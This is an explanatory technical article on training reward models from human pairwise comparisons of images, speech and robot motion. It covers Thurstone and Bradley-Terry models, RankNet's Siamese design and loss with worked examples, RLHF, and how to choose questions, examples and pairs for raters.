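# Learning reward models from human pairwise comparisons of images, speech and robot motion

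## Why people are asked to compare outputs

Learning from pairwise comparisons teaches a computer system what people want from it when nobody can write that down as a formula. In a pairwise comparison, a person called the rater sees or hears two outputs, such as two pictures, two recordings of a synthetic voice or two clips of a robot moving, and says which is better by a stated criterion. A neural network trained on many of these choices can then give any single output a numerical score, which engineers use to improve the system's outputs.

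People are asked to compare outputs because some behaviors are easier to recognize than to define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), for example, describes a simulated robot's backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant than the one trained from people's choices.

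Engineers often use a proxy score, a measurable number that stands in for the human judgment they want. Proxies can be wrong in ways obvious to anyone watching or listening. A common proxy for the quality of synthetic speech is the rate at which a transcription program gets words wrong, yet *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that this error rate can fall while the speech sounds less natural. Similarly, *HAPI* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people gave low ratings to the android faces that an emotion-recognition network scored highest for happiness. The network had learned to sort human faces into categories, not to judge how convincing a smile is.

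The generator is the system whose outputs need improving. A diffusion image model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it leaves a picture that fits a text prompt. A speech synthesiser turns written text into a recording of a voice. A robot policy takes in what the robot senses at each moment and produces its next movement. For the android's smile, the generator is just a set of motor commands that hold the face in one expression. The reward model is a separate network that learns from raters and scores the generator's outputs.

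### Comparing and rating

When people score outputs directly, a given score has no fixed meaning. In speech research, for example, listeners score each recording from 1 to 5, and researchers average the scores to get a mean opinion score. Some listeners score harshly and others generously, and the same listener's scores shift depending on the other recordings in the test.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how the rating of a speech sample depends on the other samples in the test. They started from an earlier test of 187 systems and ran new tests with only the best half, the best quarter and so on, down to the top 11 (five of which were recordings of real people). In the original test, nobody had given a recording from those 11 a mark of 1. When new listeners heard only those 11, they gave many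 1s, and the lowest-ranked system's score fell by 1.28 points, a large drop on a five-point scale. High marks still outnumbered low ones, so listeners had kept some sense of absolute quality.

The published mean opinion score of one speech synthesiser, Tacotron 2, was 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. These scores aren't comparable because the listeners, sentences and training data all differed. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, tell reviewers that a single mean opinion score "obtained in isolation is not meaningful". A reward model trained on scores pooled from several such tests would probably learn, in part, which test a recording came from.

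Comparing two outputs avoids much of the inconsistency in individual scores, because the same rater judges both outputs under the same conditions. A harsh rater and a generous one can prefer the same output even if they would give it different scores.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people are better at choosing than at scoring. They ran seven crowdsourced experiments with 100 people in each, randomly assigning each person either to give each item a number or to pick the larger of two. They then turned the numbers into choices, by checking which of two consecutive items a person had put higher, and counted the errors. People who compared the areas of circles were wrong 6% of the time, against 18% for choices derived from numbers. For the pitch of piano notes, the error rates were 20% and 31%. Comparing was also faster in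 all seven tasks, perhaps partly because it took one answer per pair instead of one per item.

It is a little surprising that comparisons did better than scores, since anyone can sort a list of scores, so scores ought to contain everything that comparisons do. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by first scoring each in their heads. However, five of the seven tasks had a correct answer, which judgments of smiles and voices don't have. In the other two tasks, the researchers could only count how often people disagreed with each other, and the advantage of comparisons was smaller. People disagreed 29% of the time when comparing advertising taglines and 31% when scoring them. For the relevance of search results, they disagreed 22% of the time when comparing and 27% when scoring.

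*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study closer to the problem. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each of three categories, and every expert both rated and compared the same works. The experts agreed more when comparing than when rating, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means that all the experts produce the same ranking. They made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 ratings, and the advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the counts.

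In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons of robot movement than consistent scores. Even when a program supplied perfectly accurate judgments in place of people, networks for simulated robots learned much better from comparisons than from scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in size. In Atari video games, neither kind of judgment was consistently better. *PAWS* (2026), a more recent method for training robot policies, also uses comparisons. Its clips are short and of fixed length because it is hard to get reliable preferences from people over long stretches of movement.

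The evidence from speech is more mixed. Finkelstein and Clark (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, repeated both rating and choice tests with listeners and found choices more reliable for comparing systems, although both tests understated their margin of error. Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs*, concluded that rating and choosing were about equally valid, but doubted that rating is faster or easier. Comparisons therefore look like the better default, though how much better depends on the task.

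A drawback of pairwise comparison is that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of outputs, so 100 images make 4,950 pairs. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, call comparing every pair unfeasible for large collections, and in practice raters see only some of the pairs.

### What a choice leaves out

A choice between two outputs carries one bit of information. A rater who finds A slightly better than B gives the same answer as one who finds it vastly better. The answer also doesn't show why the rater preferred A or whether A is good.

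Comparing works better only if its noise is low enough to make up for the lost information. Shah and colleagues worked this out for *n* judgments spread evenly over *d* items. The expected error per item shrinks in proportion to *d*/*n* under both methods, so collecting more data doesn't by itself favour either. They advise trying both on a few items with known answers, which is hard to do for something like a smile, where there is no known answer.

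One response is to also ask how strong the preference is. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lets a rater enter any value between 0 and 1, such as 0.87, instead of just "left", "right" or "equal". But this brings back the problem of raters using a scale differently, since one person's 0.87 may be another's 0.7. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that training needs information about strength, but concedes that people often don't know how to put a number on success, so it proposes asking what they would be willing to pay.

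Asking raters more questions makes it easier to learn the reasons for their choices. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large comparison of synthetic voices in Indian languages, raters first submit an overall choice that they can't change afterwards. The screen then shows six more specific qualities to judge for the same two recordings. This order stops raters from working out their reasons first and adjusting the choice to fit. For images, *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) separates the quality of the picture from how well it matches the prompt.

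A comparison shows which of two outputs a rater prefers, but not whether either is good. The voice study addresses this by letting raters answer "both good" or "both bad". Zhao and colleagues instead use ratings. They order the paintings using the comparisons, then map that order onto the 1–5 scale using a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on.

### Hidden scores

Strength of preference can be estimated from many choices, even though a single choice doesn't record it. If 95 of 100 raters pick A over B, the gap between the two is probably bigger than if 55 do. The psychologist Louis Thurstone turned this idea into a method of measurement in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), and his examples included handwriting samples and children's drawings.

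Thurstone assumed that each sample has a fixed position on a hidden scale of quality, but that the impression it makes on a person varies from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at the time. The closer two samples are on the scale, the more often the weaker one wins by chance, so we can calculate the distance between them from the share of choices each one wins. In the simplest version, the impressions vary equally for every sample and follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The distance is then 1.414 times the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left.

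The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at a similar model in 1952. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains, it is meant for experiments where "no natural measuring scale is available", such as tests of taste or smell. Each item has a positive number, its worth, and the chance that a person picks A over B is A's worth divided by the sum of the two worths. If the score is the natural logarithm of the worth, the rule becomes

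P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B.

This is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that raters prefer A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Because only the gaps matter, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4 means nothing on its own. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, estimating the chance of winning from the difference in points. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess in 1929.

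The two models make nearly the same predictions. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, Bradley and Terry's rule predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, and Thurstone's simplest version predicts 89%. Comparing such predictions with people's actual choices also helps show whether a hidden scale makes sense for those choices. Looking back on the work in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the method's unit of measurement "frankly subjective" but stressed that it still allows checks of internal consistency.

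Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product. The fitted worths of the first two are 0.108 and 0.519, so the model gives the second an 83% chance of beating the first. Tasters chose the second in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but tasters had compared both with the first two, so the model can still estimate that the third has a 62% chance of beating the fourth.

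Fitting a single hidden scale to many people's comparisons assumes that they roughly share one. Thurstone thought this assumption safe for a group unless it was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Bradley gives a small example of such a split. Two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, and one chose pork from the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons while the other chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled data show no significant difference between the diets, which does not describe either taster's preferences.

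### From scores to a better generator

Bradley's scores cover only four products, and scoring a fifth would require new tasters. A reward model computes the score from the output itself, such as the pixels of an image or the sound of a recording, so it can score outputs that no rater has judged. Training adjusts the network so that the logistic rule, applied to the difference between two outputs' scores, predicts which one raters chose. The RankNet loss measures the error in these predictions.

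How the scores are used depends on the generator. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts to get more of it. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. Normally somebody has to write the formula for the reward, but nobody could do this well for the backflip.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces that formula with a reward model. First, the generator produces outputs, and raters compare pairs of them. Second, the reward model learns to predict the raters' choices. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues ran all three steps at the same time, so raters kept comparing new clips from the generator as it improved, and the reward model kept learning from their choices.

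Reinforcement learning isn't the only option for the third step. Yang and colleagues kept the comparisons and the reward model but used the score to guide a search through the android's motor commands. Either way, the work goes through the same stages:

1. Ask: settle the question, the outputs and the pairs, and collect the raters' choices.
2. Check the raters: measure how far they agree, since a network can't learn a shared preference that doesn't exist.
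3. Train the reward model on the choices.
4. Test it on comparisons kept out of training, by counting how often it gives the preferred output the higher score.
5. Steer the generator with the score.
6. Check again: have raters compare the new outputs with the old ones, because a generator can raise its score through features that don't make the output any better.

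## How a Siamese RankNet turns choices into scores

RankNet trains a neural network to score things by showing it pairs of examples. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) developed it at Microsoft for web search and described it in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*. For each query, a search engine scores up to 1,000 pages and lists them from highest to lowest. Some earlier methods also learned the boundaries between grades such as "good match" and "excellent match". Burges and colleagues dropped the boundaries because a person searching sees only the order of the pages.

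Each training example is a pair of items and a target probability that the first should rank above the second. The Microsoft team derived its pairs from pages that people had graded one at a time, from 1 to 5. But the method uses only the pairs, so a rater's choice between two pictures or two voices works just as well.

### From two scores to a loss

For one pair of outputs, A and B, the calculation goes like this:

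1. The network takes in A and computes a single number, the score *s*(A).
2. The same network takes in B and computes *s*(B). It uses the same weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes.
3. Subtracting gives the difference *o* = *s*(A) − *s*(B).
4. The logistic function turns the difference into a predicted probability that the rater prefers A: P = e^o / (1 + e^o). This is Bradley and Terry's rule again, written slightly differently.
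5. The loss measures how far P is from the target P\*, which is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B.

The loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the prediction:

C = −P\* log P − (1 − P\*) log(1 − P)

The logarithms are natural ones. When P\* is 1 or 0, one of the two terms disappears, and the loss is just minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's actual choice. The formula gets simpler if we put in the expression for P. Since log P = *o* − log(1 + e^o) and log(1 − P) = −log(1 + e^o), most of it cancels, leaving

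C = −P\**o* + log(1 + e^o).

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the network predicts a 0.69 probability that the rater will choose A. The loss is 0.37 if the rater chooses A and 1.17 if the rater chooses B.

### One update

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight, it works out how the loss would change if the weight grew slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the difference *o* is

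dC/d*o* = −P\* + e^o / (1 + e^o) = P − P\*.

In other words, it is the prediction minus the target. Because *o* is *s*(A) − *s*(B), the two scores get equal and opposite pushes. When the rater chooses A, the update tends to raise A's score and lower B's. For any single weight *w* in the network, the chain rule gives

∂C/∂*w* = (P − P\*) × (∂*s*(A)/∂*w* − ∂*s*(B)/∂*w*).

Burges and colleagues compute this by running the network on the first item, storing the intermediate values, running it on the second, and subtracting one set of derivatives from the other. The rest of the training is backpropagation, the standard way to calculate derivatives in a neural network.

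For example, a network with only two weights might score pictures of smiles from the height of the mouth corners and the brightness of the picture. It multiplies each measurement by its weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 0.4. Picture A measures 2 for mouth corners and 1 for brightness, so it scores 1.2. Picture B measures 0 and 1, so it scores 0.4.

If the rater prefers A, P − P\* is −0.31. The pictures differ by 2 in mouth corners and not at all in brightness, so the gradient is −0.62 for the first weight and 0 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises from 0.4 to 0.462. A now scores 1.32 and B still scores 0.4. The predicted probability rises to 0.72 and the loss falls to 0.33.

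If the rater prefers B, the push is stronger and goes the other way. P − P\* is 0.69, the first weight falls to 0.262, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A drops to 0.63. (Real steps are much smaller. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, gives typical step sizes of 0.001 to 0.00001.)

The brightness weight doesn't change in either case, because both pictures are equally bright. In this simple network, a comparison gives information only about features that differ between the two outputs.

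The size of the push depends on how wrong the prediction was. For a pair in which the rater chose A:

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance of A | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.01 | 5.01 | 0.99 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Two equal scores still get a push of 0.5, so training moves them apart. When the network is badly wrong, the loss grows roughly linearly with the error, and the push never exceeds 1. Burges and colleagues expected this loss to handle mislabelled pairs better than squared error, because the push from squared error keeps growing with the mistake.

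The gradients are largest when the network confidently ranks a pair opposite to the rater's choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) incorrectly describes them as largest for pairs with similar scores. Large gradients are useful if the network is mistaken. But if the rater clicked the wrong button, the wrong label produces nearly the largest possible gradient, so the protection against mislabelled pairs is only partial.

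### Pairs for training, single outputs for use

Training needs pairs because no output A has a recorded correct score to compare with *s*(A). The rater's choice is evidence about the difference between two scores, so the loss needs both.

After training, the network can score each output by itself. To rank 1,000 pages, it runs 1,000 times, whereas a network that could only compare pages would have 499,500 possible pairs to choose from. Burges and colleagues thought evaluating pairs would be far too slow for many applications. A single score is also more convenient for improving a generator, because a new output can be scored without choosing something to compare it with.

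This design is older than RankNet. In the late 1980s, Tesauro trained networks to choose backgammon moves using records of Tesauro's own expert choices (*Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*). Tesauro's earlier networks had learned from numerical scores for individual moves, but scoring every legal move is very slow, and Tesauro argued that experts in many fields don't think in absolute scores anyway.

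A network that takes in two positions and outputs which is better doesn't need scores, but its choices can be inconsistent. It might rank A above B when A is the first input and B above A when A is the second. It might also rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Tesauro prevented both problems by splitting the network into two matching halves. Each half takes in only one position and reduces it to a single number, and numbers always have a consistent order. Only one half has to be stored, since the other is a copy with the sign of its output reversed.

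On the largest and hardest category of positions, the comparison network matched the expert's choice 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the older network trained on scores. The comparison network had about 300 weights, and the older one had 8,000. The two networks used different descriptions of the board, so the improvement may not all come from training on comparisons.

The name "Siamese" comes from work at Bell Laboratories on detecting forged signatures. In *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994) used two identical subnetworks, each of which turned one signature into a list of features. The output was the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Training pushed it towards 1 for two genuine signatures and towards −1 for a genuine signature and a forgery. After training, they ran only one subnetwork and compared its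 output with a stored profile of the signer.

A preference has to reverse when you swap the two outputs, so RankNet subtracts one score from the other. The signature network instead uses a cosine, which measures whether two signatures are alike and stays the same when you swap them. Burges and colleagues mention RankNet's resemblance to the signature network in a footnote, adding that the cosine leads to different update equations. A "Siamese RankNet" therefore has the signature network's shared weights but combines the twin networks' outputs by subtraction. Yang and colleagues used this design for their android, with RankNet's logistic function and cross-entropy loss.

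Köppel, Segner and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise learning to rank by neural networks revisited*, credit Tesauro with the shared weights and prove that the design always gives consistent comparisons. If the network ranks A above B and B above C, then *s*(A) − *s*(B) and *s*(B) − *s*(C) are both positive, so their sum, *s*(A) − *s*(C), is positive too. This holds for any scoring model. The design also means that each pair needs to appear in only one order during training.

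However, this consistency comes from the network's design, so it doesn't show whether the raters were consistent. Köppel and colleagues point out that RankNet will order all the items even if the data order only some of them.

### Why a network is needed

We could also skip the network and fit a separate score for each output, as Bradley did for the four versions of a product. This works when there are few items and many comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of a public chatbot contest with 130 systems and over 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per system.

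Training data for reward models is usually much sparser. Sun and colleagues describe a typical case in which each output appears in just one comparison, so *N* outputs have only *N*/2 comparisons. That isn't nearly enough to estimate a separate score for each output, because we would know only that it won once or lost once.

A network avoids this by computing the score from features that many outputs share. In the toy example, one choice changed the weight for mouth corners, which changes the score of every picture where that measurement isn't zero. Springall introduced a statistical version of this idea in 1973, replacing the separate Bradley–Terry scores with a weighted sum of each item's features. But if raters care about something that the network's features don't capture, the scores won't reflect it, even with more comparisons.

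### Ties and split votes

If the rater finds A and B equally good, we can set the target P\* to 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. The loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal, and a gap between them raises it by the same amount whichever score is higher. For scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the push is 0.19 and moves them closer together.

Burges and colleagues tested whether training on ties helps. They generated artificial data with a known correct ranking, sorted the items into six levels, and trained networks with and without ties, which were pairs from the same level. With 100 training items, the networks ordered 59.5% of test pairs correctly without ties and 59.6% with them. With 5,000 items, the figures were 69.0% and 68.8%. (The paper calls these numbers errors, but they match its accuracies for the same task.) Including ties added about 20% more training pairs but made essentially no difference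 to accuracy.

Köppel and colleagues go further and recommend leaving ties out. In a search engine, the order of two equally relevant pages doesn't matter, so forcing their scores to be equal only restricts the network. I would be careful about applying either result to raters, though, because these ties came from grouping items into levels.

A tie means the rater judged two outputs to be about equally good, so it is worth keeping if the scores are meant to show how much outputs differ in quality. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) keeps ties and gives each image in a tied pair a target of 0.5. If a rater answers "can't tell" because a recording didn't play, dropping the pair makes more sense, since a target of 0.5 would pull the two scores together without evidence that the outputs are equally good.

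Targets can also come from several raters. If 7 out of 10 prefer A, P\* is 0.7, and the loss is lowest when the network also predicts 0.7, which requires a score difference of 0.85. The network already predicts 0.69 for the pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, so its scores would hardly change.

Entering the ten choices separately gives the same result. Seven losses of 0.37 and three of 1.17 average 0.61, which is also the loss for a single target of 0.7. The single target leaves out only the number of raters. Seven out of ten and 70 out of 100 both give 0.7, so the pair with 100 raters should get ten times the weight.

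### What the size of a score means

As with Bradley and Terry's scores, adding the same number to all of RankNet's scores changes neither the predictions nor the loss. Burges and colleagues chose a loss with this property so that the network wouldn't have to learn something that doesn't affect the ranking. Engineers can therefore put the zero point wherever is convenient. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained a language model to write better summaries, shifted the scores after training so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. A positive score then means that the reward model rates a summary above the average human-written one.

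If raters only compare outputs made from the same prompt, the network could also add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss. So if a picture of a dog scores higher than a picture of a bridge, the difference may not reflect anything a rater judged. Comparisons between outputs from different prompts would help determine these constants, and Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt.

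The scale of the scores depends on how noisy the choices are. Sun and colleagues show this with a version of Thurstone's varying impressions. If the random errors in the impressions follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the chance of preferring A is exactly the logistic function of

(quality of A − quality of B) / spread of the errors.

The choices only reveal the ratio of the true difference to the spread. Suppose the true difference is 2. If the spread is 1, people prefer A 88% of the time and the fitted scores differ by 2. If the spread is 2, because the raters are tired or the question is vague, they prefer A 73% of the time and the fitted scores differ by only 1, even though the outputs are the same. So a difference of 1 in one reward model isn't necessarily equivalent to a difference of 1 in another.

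The length of training can also affect the scale. If the network already ranks every training pair correctly and all the targets are 0 or 1, doubling every score still lowers the loss, so the scores can keep growing as long as training continues. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that engineers usually train on each comparison only once, to avoid overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data that don't hold for new outputs).

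This matters when the score is combined with something else, such as a penalty, but not when picking the better of two outputs from the same prompt, which only requires ranking them correctly.

### How the probabilities fit together

Because every prediction comes from a difference between scores, the predictions for different pairs constrain each other. Suppose raters prefer A to B, and B to C, each with probability 0.6. Each preference then has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Each score difference is the logarithm of the odds, so when the differences add, the odds multiply. The odds of preferring A to C must therefore be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25 = 0.69.

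Burges and colleagues write the general rule as

P(A over C) = pq / (1 + 2pq − p − q),

where *p* is the probability of preferring A to B and *q* is the probability of preferring B to C. Confidence builds up along a chain. With 0.6 at every step, the first item beats the one three places below it with probability 0.77 and the one ten places below it with probability 0.98. If every step is 0.5, all the other probabilities are 0.5 too.

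It follows that if any number of items are placed in a row, in any order, choosing a probability for each pair of neighbours fixes the probability for every other pair. For 100 images, 99 probabilities determine those for all 4,950 pairs. The proof is to turn each neighbouring probability into a score difference, add up the differences between any two items, and turn the total back into a probability.

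Burges and colleagues state the theorem for all probabilities from 0 to 1, but it can fail when probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. If A is certain to beat B and B is certain to lose to C, the rule for A and C gives 0/0. We then know that B is the worst of the three, but not how A compares with C. The theorem holds if every probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

The theorem assumes that we know the neighbouring probabilities exactly, so it doesn't justify collecting only 99 comparisons. In practice, measurement errors build up along the chain. With 100 raters per pair and a true probability of 0.6, the typical error in each score difference is about 0.2. Over 99 steps, it grows to about 2, which is enough to turn a true probability of 50% into a prediction of 88%.

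Real choices don't always follow the rule. Suppose raters prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.6 but split evenly between A and C. No three scores can produce these numbers. RankNet will still train on them, and if the three pairs count equally, its best fit predicts 0.53 for A over B, 0.53 for B over C and 0.57 for A over C. The scores look normal, so the only sign of trouble is a loss that doesn't go down. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all with the same probability, the best fit is three equal scores.

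### Is this different from Bradley and Terry's model?

Burges and colleagues called the assumption behind Bradley and Terry's model "overly restrictive" for their needs, because it can't reproduce a simple ranking in which A certainly beats B, B certainly beats C and A certainly beats C. In the model, A is certain to beat B only if B's worth is 0 compared with A's, and then B can't be certain to beat C.

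But RankNet can't predict a choice with certainty either, because its prediction, e^o / (1 + e^o), is below 1 for any finite score difference o. A difference of 4.6 gives 0.99 and a difference of 6.9 gives 0.999. Bradley and Terry's worths give the same probabilities at ratios of 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. The two formulas are identical, since a score is the logarithm of a worth.

RankNet accepts 1 as a target probability, and the Bradley-Terry model can also be fitted to data in which one item always wins, although its fitted worths then grow towards infinity. The main difference between the models is that RankNet computes its scores from the items' features. Christiano and colleagues dealt with certainty in another way in their work on robot movement, by assuming that raters sometimes make mistakes however far apart the two scores are.

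### The same loss in RLHF

The reward models used in RLHF for language models have the same loss as RankNet. If we always call the preferred output A, the target is always 1, and RankNet's loss becomes

C = −*o* + log(1 + e^o) = log(1 + e^(−o)) = −log P.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, trains its reward model with this same loss, the negative logarithm of the logistic function of the preferred response's score minus the other response's score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* uses it too, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes it as the standard recipe. These reward models are far larger than the networks of 2005, and they take in a prompt along with the response.

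Some reward models for images are trained with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), for example, minimises the KL divergence between the rater's preference and the network's prediction. This is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus a quantity that depends only on the target, so the gradients are identical. Only the loss values differ, with a perfectly predicted tie having a KL divergence of 0 and a cross-entropy of 0.69.

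Both lines of work also found similar ways to save computation by processing related pairs together. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and nine responses make 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this, and the network had to score each response only once. For search, Burges had described in 2010 how to add up how much each pair pushes a page's score up or down, then update the weights once per query. Training time had grown nearly with the square of the number of pages per query, and this change made the growth nearly linear.

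LambdaRank, a successor to RankNet developed for search, matters less here. RankNet treats every wrongly ordered pair alike, but people who search mostly look at the first few results. Burges gives an example in which a relevant page drops three places from the top of the list while another relevant page, lower in the list, rises five. The number of wrongly ordered pairs falls from 13 to 11, yet the results are worse for the user. LambdaRank multiplies each pair's push by how much swapping the two pages would change a measure of the list's quality, which gives more weight to the top.

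A reward model usually scores outputs that aren't in a list, and it has to distinguish bad from mediocre as well as good from excellent, because a generator may start out producing bad outputs. Treating all pairs equally suits that purpose better than emphasizing the top of a ranking, which would make more sense for a reward model that only has to pick the best of many finished outputs. Even for search, Köppel and colleagues found that a RankNet with modern training techniques could compete with methods that train on whole lists.

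## Choosing the question, the examples and the pairs

RankNet fits its scores to whatever comparisons it gets, so the wording of the question, the outputs in the collection and the choice of pairs limit what the scores can mean. Mistakes in these choices are expensive because fixing them usually requires new comparisons from the raters.

### The question

Suppose raters compare two smiles on a robot's face. If we ask which is "stronger", as Yang and colleagues did for their android, a huge grin will probably beat a mild one, and a generator guided by the score may learn to exaggerate. Asking which is "more natural" may favour the mild smile. Asking which is "more realistic" leads raters to compare the smiles with human faces, which counts against a cartoonish smile that people might like. Asking which smile they prefer lets raters consider every quality, but each rater decides what matters.

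Narrow questions are easier to interpret, but they leave out more than broad ones. Raters for *HPSv3* (2025), an image reward model, weighed beauty, fit to the prompt and overall coherence in a single choice, with no fixed standard. *CSAW-M* (2021), a collection of breast X-rays, instead tied the question to a practical decision by having experts choose the image in which it was "harder to be certain there is no tumor".

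Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wording alone in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people a game in which a vehicle loses points for moving and gains them for collecting coins and reaching a goal, then had them compare pairs of short paths. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The answers can differ because a decision that is usually bad, such as buying a lottery ticket, can still have a good outcome.

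Asking about immediate outcomes made people judge more by the points collected along the path. The effect was small but statistically significant, with nine people per group. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge the decisions. Both wordings led to reward functions that produced near-optimal driving more often, as long as the learning method assumed that people were judging what the question asked about.

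Wording can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but the question significantly shifted their choices towards judging the decisions instead. It is worth trying a question on a few people and asking what they based their choices on.

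### The examples

A reward model is most reliable on outputs like the ones its raters saw, so the source of the examples matters too.

Random outputs cover the widest range, but most of them may be bad. For example, random motor settings for an android often produce no recognisable expression. A reward model trained on random outputs learns to tell terrible ones from mediocre ones, but has few examples for learning the differences between excellent ones.

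Examples can also come from the best outputs of an earlier search. Yang and colleagues took their android faces from such a search and picked 100 that differed from each other as much as possible. This gives raters useful distinctions to make among plausible faces, but a model trained on few failures may give a high score to a broken output. The collection also keeps the biases of whatever guided the search. If the old score was low for a certain kind of smile, raters will see few examples of it.

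Outputs from the current generator are the most relevant to its next improvement, but they go out of date as it changes. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this with simulated robots in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In a simple navigation task, common ways of choosing clips often picked movements that the current policy no longer made. The answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little for the policy. Choosing only recent clips worked much better. When they took 20% or 50% of the clips from the robot's whole history, performance on walking and running tasks fell.

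That result applies when raters keep answering questions while the generator learns. If there is only one round of questions, the reward model has to score everything the generator produces later, so a mixture of random, current and good outputs seems safer. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to get a spread of quality, which is to group new clips by the reward model's predicted scores and take one clip from near the middle of each group.

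### Comparing all pairs or sorting

Comparing every pair makes the fewest assumptions, but it takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 items, while merge sort needs at most 573. Merge sort joins single items into longer and longer sorted lists. To join two lists, the rater compares the best remaining item of each, and the winner moves to the new list. This repeats until one list is empty, and then the rest of the other list goes at the bottom of the new one. No method can guarantee a complete ranking of 100 items with fewer than 525 two-way answers, because the items have about 2^525 possible orders.

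Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, tested sorting on 50 brain scans. Two technicians judged how badly movement had blurred each scan. They needed 206 and 211 comparisons to sort the scans, while comparing every pair took 1,225. Their rankings also agreed slightly better with sorting (0.77 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement).

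Sorting reduced the number of comparisons more than it reduced the time. The more experienced technician spent 3.17 seconds on each comparison when sorting and 1.23 seconds when working through all pairs, so the total fell only from 25 minutes to 11. Jang and colleagues suggest that the technicians may have hurried because they knew they had 1,225 pairs to compare. If so, a long list of questions also lowers the quality of each answer.

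A computer can make the easy comparisons. *EZ-Sort* (Park, Chung and Jang, 2025) first puts images in a rough order using CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. During the sort, people compare only the pairs for which the program's prediction is uncertain. The table gives the number of human comparisons for each method.

| Method | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
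|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 435 | 1,225 | 4,950 |
| Merge sort, at most | 119 | 237 | 573 |
| Jang's sorting method, as counted by Park and colleagues | 126 | 240 | 582 |
| Sorting with easy pairs automated | 89 | 142 | 467 |

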